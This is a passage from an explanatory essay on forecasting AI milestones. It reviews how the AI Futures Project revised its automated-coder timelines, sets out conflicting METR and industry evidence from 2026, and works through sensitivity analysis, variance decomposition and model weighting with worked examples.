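The last point is a fair reason to publish the model but not to trust its dates. The argument about very long tasks is plausible, because someone who can do a task that takes a century probably has most of the skills for one that takes a millennium. But it has little bearing on tasks of 15 minutes to 1.5 months, the range Jurkovic's forecast covers. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves said that without the shrinking doubling times, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, though the probability would still be above 10% if one accepted the rest of the model.

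Curves that reach infinity have misled forecasters before. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that in 1960 three researchers fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

Li and colleagues study a model of AI research in which improvements arrive at random and each one speeds up the next. Even if every parameter is known, the point where the curve becomes infinite has a range of possible dates, and the width of that range stays a constant proportion of the time remaining. In a related model, any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it removes the infinite point, although growth still accelerates. They do not offer these results as forecasts, but real laboratories take time to train and deploy new models, which is a good reason not to let a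 forecast depend on the part of the curve just before the infinite point.

### How the forecasters revised their model

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025 and changed the milestone to an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland cut his estimate of the doubling time to 4.5 months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

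If the horizon doubles steadily from Opus 4.5's 27 minutes, Kokotajlo's faster doubling rate changes the forecast more than his lower requirement does. The faster rate shortens the wait for a three-year horizon from 75 months to 55. Lowering the requirement to one year then shortens it to 48. His actual median moved by less than the combined 27 months because his model includes accelerating growth.

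There is more reason to doubt the cut in the requirement than the cut in the doubling time, because METR's measurements supported the faster growth, while nobody has observed what horizon an automated coder needs. An impressive new model had also already raised the present level. If the forecaster lowers the requirement because of that same model, the model reduces the gap twice. This can be justified if the model was more useful in practice than would be expected from its measured horizon, which seems to be what Kokotajlo meant.

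In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. The forecasters added two measures: the leading AI developer's revenue, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

They gave uplift the most weight. In the simplest version of this method, uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the crossing in May 2028.

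| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 months |
| Current uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 months |
| Current uplift of 1.04, his approximate lower bound | 44 months |

This forecast depends more on the present level, and less on the required level, than the time-horizon forecast did. Uplifts of 1.04 and 1.2 are hard to tell apart in a workplace, but they are 2.3 doublings apart, or almost a year.

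The three measures gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters and ran them through a shared model. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results.

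The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a forecaster who wants the real-world probability of an automated coder has to account for possible halts and bans separately.

The model gave Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, a 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. These probabilities imply a hazard rate of about 27% a year until 2030 and 14% a year for the next five years. The hazard rate in Sevilla and Riedel's forecast kept rising, but Halstead's falls because he allows for the possibility that the trend is misleading, which becomes more likely if 2030 passes without an automated coder.

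### Conflicting evidence from November 2026

The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by late November 2026, but there was new evidence about the growth rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the METR study that found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the rate of improvement since October 2025 had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain.

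Dividing the 28-month wait by 1.9, which gives 15 months, would count part of the acceleration twice, because the four-month doubling time already reflects some models released after October 2025. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

The study also casts doubt on one input to the uplift method. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Kokotajlo's uplift estimates draw partly on earlier surveys of Anthropic staff, although he allowed for exaggeration.

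Commentators drew opposite conclusions that month. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took METR's result as a sign that progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argued that both METR's chart and *AI 2027* greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. In the internal OpenAI data he used, the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied.

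Both measurements can be correct, because benchmark tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, while real projects involve other people and goals that change along the way. Naam has only five months of data from one company, but that measure is closer to what the automated coder must do, which is replace engineers in their actual jobs.

The choice between the two measures can move the date by years. Suppose the horizon on real work is a tenth of the benchmark horizon, or 1.6 hours instead of 16. If both double every four months, the horizon on real work reaches a work-year after 41 months, compared with 28 for the benchmark horizon. If the horizon on real work doubles every seven months, it takes six years.

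## Which parameters decide the answer

One or two inputs usually decide the answer in a model of time, and a forecaster could get several of the others badly wrong without changing it much. For example, a forecast of AI progress can move by years if the assumed growth rate changes, but hardly at all if the required level does.

### How far the probability moves

The curve P = 1 − exp(−H) has a slope of exp(−H), so a small change in the cumulative hazard H changes the probability P by exp(−H) times as much. If the hazard rate rises by 10% throughout the window, H rises by 0.1 × H. Putting these together gives

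change in P ≈ H × exp(−H) × proportional change in the hazard

The product H × exp(−H) has a slope of (1 − H) × exp(−H), which is zero at H = 1. The product peaks there at 0.368, so a 10% change in the hazard moves P by at most about 3.7 points. (The exact figures at H = 1 are 3.5 points for a rise and 3.9 for a fall.)

| Cumulative hazard H | P | Change in P if the hazard changes by 10% | The same change as a share of P |
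|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.1 points | 10% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 9.5% |
| 0.48 | 38% | 3.0 points | 7.8% |
| 1 | 63% | 3.7 points | 5.8% |
| 2 | 86% | 2.7 points | 3.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.3 points | 0.3% |

Adding 10% to H barely changes the probability that the milestone has arrived if H is very small or very large. In the first case 10% of H is a tiny amount, and in the second the milestone has almost certainly arrived already.

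A small change in percentage points can be a large relative change. If the probability of a code-breaking quantum computer doubles from 1% to 2%, the expected damage and the amount worth spending on protection also double. Relative changes also matter when the milestone is very likely, because someone whose plans depend on it cares about the chance that it won't arrive. At H = 5 that chance is 0.67%, and a 10% rise in the hazard cuts it to 0.41%.

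The deadline therefore affects which parameter matters most. At 3% a year, H reaches 1 after 33 years, so an error in the rate changes forecasts for around 2060 the most. For later deadlines, the never share matters more. Raising it from zero to 10% lowers P by 3.8 points over 16 years and by 9.5 points over 100 years, while a 10% error in the hazard changes P by only 1.5 points over 100 years.

### Changing one input at a time

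The simplest sensitivity test moves one input to a low and a high value and holds the others at their best guesses. In the earlier 16-year example, better research tools raise a 3% base hazard by half from 2030 onward, which gives a probability of 49.1% before adjusting for the halt and the never share. If h is the base hazard and m is the multiplier, the cumulative hazard is H = h × (3 + 13m).

| Input | Best guess | Values tried | Probability |
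|---|---|---|---|
| Base hazard | 3% a year | 1% and 9% | 20% and 87% |
| Multiplier | 1.5 | 1 and 2 | 38% and 58% |
| Year the tools take effect | 2030 | 2033 and 2027 | 47% and 51% |
| Meaning of "by 2043" | Start of the year | Start and end of the year | 49% and 51% |

The probability is almost equally sensitive to the base hazard and the multiplier. A 10% change in the base hazard moves it by 3.4 points, and a 10% change in the multiplier moves it by 3.0. The base hazard has a much larger effect in the table because its range is wider, with a high value nine times the low one, compared with only twice for the multiplier. The ranking is therefore meaningless if the ranges are chosen carelessly.

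The table also leaves out combinations of changes. A 1% hazard without better tools gives 15%, and a 9% hazard with a multiplier of 2 gives 93%, so the full range is wider than any single row shows. The multiplier's effect also depends on the base hazard. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 2 adds 10 percentage points at a base hazard of 1%, 20 at 3%, and 16 at 9%.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based analysis, often named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, changes all the inputs together. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution, calculates the answer for many combinations, and works out how much of the variance in the answers comes from each input. The small example below has two inputs, each with three equally likely values.

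| Base hazard | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 1.5 | Multiplier 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 3% | 38% | 49% | 58% | 48% |
| 9% | 76% | 87% | 93% | 85% |
| Mean | 43% | 52% | 59% | 51% |

The nine answers have a variance of 0.0756, or a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. The three row means have a variance of 0.0713, which is 94% of the total. This share is the first-order Sobol index of the base hazard, the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned the true base hazard. The variance of the column means, which reflects the multiplier, is 5% of the total. The remaining 0.4% comes from the interaction between the base hazard and the multiplier.

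These shares also depend on the ranges. If research narrowed the possible base hazards to 2.5%, 3% or 3.5%, the multiplier would account for 76% of the variance, although the total variance would be much smaller. The analysis is therefore a good guide to what to investigate next, and that priority changes as the forecaster learns more.

Interactions matter more when one input determines whether another has any effect. One example adds a 50% chance of a halt starting in 2032 to the plain 3% hazard. The halt would last either one year or nine, with equal probability. Whether the halt happens accounts for 43% of the variance, its length for 29%, and their interaction for another 29%. Because the length has no effect without a halt, its first-order index of 29% understates its importance, while its total index, which includes the interaction, is 57%.

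With many inputs, a grid becomes too large, so forecasters sample random combinations instead. The standard method for dividing the forecast's variance among the inputs assumes that they are independent. If a high base hazard tends to occur with better research tools, some of the variance can't be attributed to either one alone.

### Averaging over uncertain rates

Uncertainty about the hazard rate also lowers the central estimate. Equal weight on 1% and 5% a year gave 35% over 16 years, while a single rate of 3%, their mean, would give 38%. A wider spread around the same mean lowers it further. Equally weighted rates of 0.5% and 5.5% give 7.7% and 58.5%, which average to 33%.

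The average is lower because the curve for P flattens as the hazard rises. Going from 3% to 5.5% adds 20 points, while going from 3% to 0.5% removes 30. For a window of T years, a good approximation to the gap is

½ × T² × variance of the rate × exp(−H)

Here the variance is 0.025², or 0.000625, and the formula gives a gap of 5.0 points, the same as the exact calculation. Over one year the gap is 0.03 points. Over 50 years, where the approximation no longer works well, the mean rate gives 78% and the correct average is 58%.

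After ten years without the milestone, the weights on the low and high rates move from 50–50 to 62–38, and the expected rate falls from 3% to 2.4% a year. The milestone then has a 12% probability of arriving in the remaining six years, compared with 16% for a forecaster who kept the 3% mean.

### Weights over whole models

A *hyperprior* extends this averaging from rates to whole models. The forecaster gives each model an initial weight, multiplies it by the probability of the record so far under that model, and divides by the sum of these products across all models to get the new weight.

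Davidson at first thought this updating was optional, then found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. In one of his examples, someone gives 50% weight to the theory that each press of a button has a 50% chance of making a sound, and 50% to the theory that the button never makes one. With fixed weights, every press has a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance of at least one sound in three presses is 58%. But that chance can't be more than 50% if there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound.

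Updating the weights on the models matters most when the models give different probabilities to AGI not having arrived by the end of 2020. With equal initial weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as of the end of 2020, is 9.5% if the weights stay fixed. Updating cuts the weight on 1/10 from a third to 7% and lowers the chance to 5.4%. With only 1/100 and 1/1000, updating lowers the chance from 5.2% to 4.4%.

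For his final estimate, Davidson combined the calendar-year, researcher-year and compute models with a chance that AGI is impossible.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on a late start time | None | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar-year model | 50% | 30% | 10% |
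| Initial weight on researcher-year model | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute models | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by the end of 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson calls the low and high columns quite extreme because they change almost every input at once, in the same direction. They show how widely his method's answers can vary, but not which input is responsible for the variation.

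His more precise figures for the central case range from 7.3% to 8.0%, and his formulas reproduce the 7.3%. The next table starts from 7.3% and recalculates the result with one change at a time.

| Change to the central case | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| First-trial probability of 1/1000, or 1/100 | 4.8%, or 10% |
| Only calendar-year trials, or only compute trials | 3.7%, or 12% |
| Research growth of 3%, or 21% | 5.9%, or 7.9% |
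| Largest run costing $100 million, or $100 billion | 6.5%, or 8.8% |
| Initial weight of 20%, or zero, on AGI being impossible | 6.3%, or 8.5% |

Davidson concluded that the first-trial probability matters most. This is clearly true of the calendar-year model, where the same two values give 1.5% and 8.9%. The first-trial probability has less effect on the combined estimate, because two of the compute methods derive their starting chance from the brain and from evolution. The choice of trial matters at least as much, although putting all the weight on one kind of trial is an extreme test.

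The evolutionary method has an especially large effect. It has 15% of the initial weight but contributes 2.8 of the 7.3 percentage points because its start time is late. Removing it and scaling up the other weights lowers the result to 5.5%.

The number of virtual successes matters little in the central case, where Davidson found that using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the result from 7.3% to 6.6%. It matters more in optimistic models, which gave AGI a good chance of arriving before 2020. In his high case for researcher-years alone, the same change lowers the result from 15% to 8.8%.

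The start time shows why changing one input at a time can mislead. Starting the calendar-year and researcher-year models in 2000 raises the probability to only 7.4% according to Davidson, or to about 8.1% when recalculated from his formulas. Raising the first-trial probability to 1/100 alone gives 10%. If the effects simply added, the two changes together would give about 11%, but they give 13%. The combined effect is larger because a high first-trial probability makes past failures count heavily against AGI, and a late start time removes most of those failures.

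Raising an input can increase the result up to a point and then reduce it. With a 20% initial weight on AGI being impossible, raising the first-trial probability in the calendar-year model from 1/1000 to 1/50 increases the result from 1.2% to 7.9%. Raising it further, to 1/10, reduces the result to 5.9%, because the failures are then strong evidence that AGI is impossible.

Time passing without AGI changed the answer more than most of these inputs do. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6% when he also assumed no AGI by 2025.

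### Does the model only return its author's prior?

A critic could say that these calculations just return the belief the forecaster put in. Epoch AI's observation that Davidson's framework "leans very heavily on the first-trial probability" gives this criticism some support.

One way to test the charge is to change the first-trial probability by 10% and see how much the result changes. The figures below are for the calendar-year model with one virtual success, counting failures from 1956.

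| First-trial probability | AGI in 2021–2036 | Relative change in the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 9.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/2 | 20% | 0.2% |

For a forecaster who starts at 1/1000, the charge is almost entirely right, because the model does little more than multiply the starting belief by 16 years. At 1/100, nearly half of the change disappears, and at Laplace's 1/2, the record of failure almost alone determines the answer.

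This version of the model can't give more than 20% for 2021–2036, however high the first-trial probability is. To get a higher figure, an optimist has to change another input and defend the change. Moving the start time to 2000 raises the ceiling to 44%, so the argument would then be about when serious attempts at AGI began.

So the criticism is strongest against low forecasts, and the remedy for those is better evidence for the starting rate. It is also stronger when the forecaster adjusts the inputs to suit the output, as Davidson sometimes did.

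### When the form of the model is uncertain

The tests so far change the numbers but keep the formulas fixed. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates distinguishes parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values of a model's inputs, from structural uncertainty, which is doubt about how the model combines them. The EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) page lists an entry by Froolow on structural uncertainty in AI risk models.

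A model's structure can matter even when forecasters agree about one date. The four models below all give a 38% chance of arrival in the 16 years from the start of 2027. The learned rate is an estimate that assumes one virtual success and falls with each failure.

| Model | By the start of 2032 | By 2043, if nothing arrives before 2032 | By the start of 2077 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rate | 16% | 26% | 66% |
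| Constant hazard with a 20% never share | 15% | 27% | 69% |
| Constant hazard | 14% | 28% | 78% |
| Three equally hard steps in sequence | 3% | 36% | 97% |

The sequence gives about a fifth of the learned rate's probability of arrival by 2032. By 2077, it leaves a 3% chance of no arrival, compared with 34% under the learned rate. Adjusting the constant hazard would not reveal these differences, because any constant hazard that gives 38% by 2043 gives the same figures for the other dates. A forecaster with good evidence about 2043 can mostly ignore the model's structure for that date, but not when extending the forecast to others.

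A hyperprior can include all four models, and a variance-based analysis can treat the choice between them as another input. But both methods cover only the models that somebody has thought of, and there is no natural list of possible models to base the weights on.

A model's structure also includes the links between its inputs. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model of existential risk from AI built from layers of protection, and warns about the limits of such "linear" models. He argues that for someone with no reason to favour any particular values, the relationships between the layers make the estimated risk higher than it first appears. The ten-step forecast of transformative AGI had a similar problem, because its answer depended on how success at one step affected the next.

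### What to report

A forecaster should give both a central figure and a range, and say what produced the range. A reader learns much more from "33%, or 8% to 59% depending on which of two rates is right" than from "33%". The range should come from combinations of inputs the forecaster finds believable, since setting every input to its most pessimistic value gives a very unlikely case.

A range of probabilities still doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends rating the strength of the evidence for and against an outcome separately, and expressing the results as two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. If 10% of the weight of evidence supports arrival, 30% supports no arrival and the rest leaves the matter open, Belief is 10% and Plausibility is 70%. A reader who saw only a central estimate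 of 38% would not know how little evidence supported it.

The report should also name the parameter that decides the answer and give the value at which the conclusion reverses. To find that value, the forecaster starts from the probability at which a decision would change, converts it to a cumulative hazard, and solves for the input. In the 16-year example H is 22.5 times the base hazard, so

reversal value = −ln(1 − decision probability) / 22.5

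Suppose a company will prepare for the milestone if its probability is above 25%. To reverse the decision to prepare, the hazard rate would have to fall from the best guess of 3% a year to below 1.3%. Alternatively, the multiplier would have to fall from 1.5 to below 0.5, meaning that the new tools would more than halve the hazard instead of raising it. The company can therefore prepare without settling the exact numbers.

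If the company instead needs a probability above 50%, the reversal value is a base hazard of 3.08% a year. The forecast of 49.1% falls just short, but nobody can estimate a base hazard to within 0.08 percentage points, so the model is too imprecise for that decision.

The parameter that decides the answer can be the weight given to a source of evidence rather than a rate. In Gershteyn and Alber's forecast for breaking elliptic-curve encryption by 2035, it is the weight on expert surveys. The surveys imply a probability of about 32%, while the hardware trends imply one close to zero. A bank that would replace its encryption at a 10% risk should do so if it gives the surveys more than about 31% of the weight.
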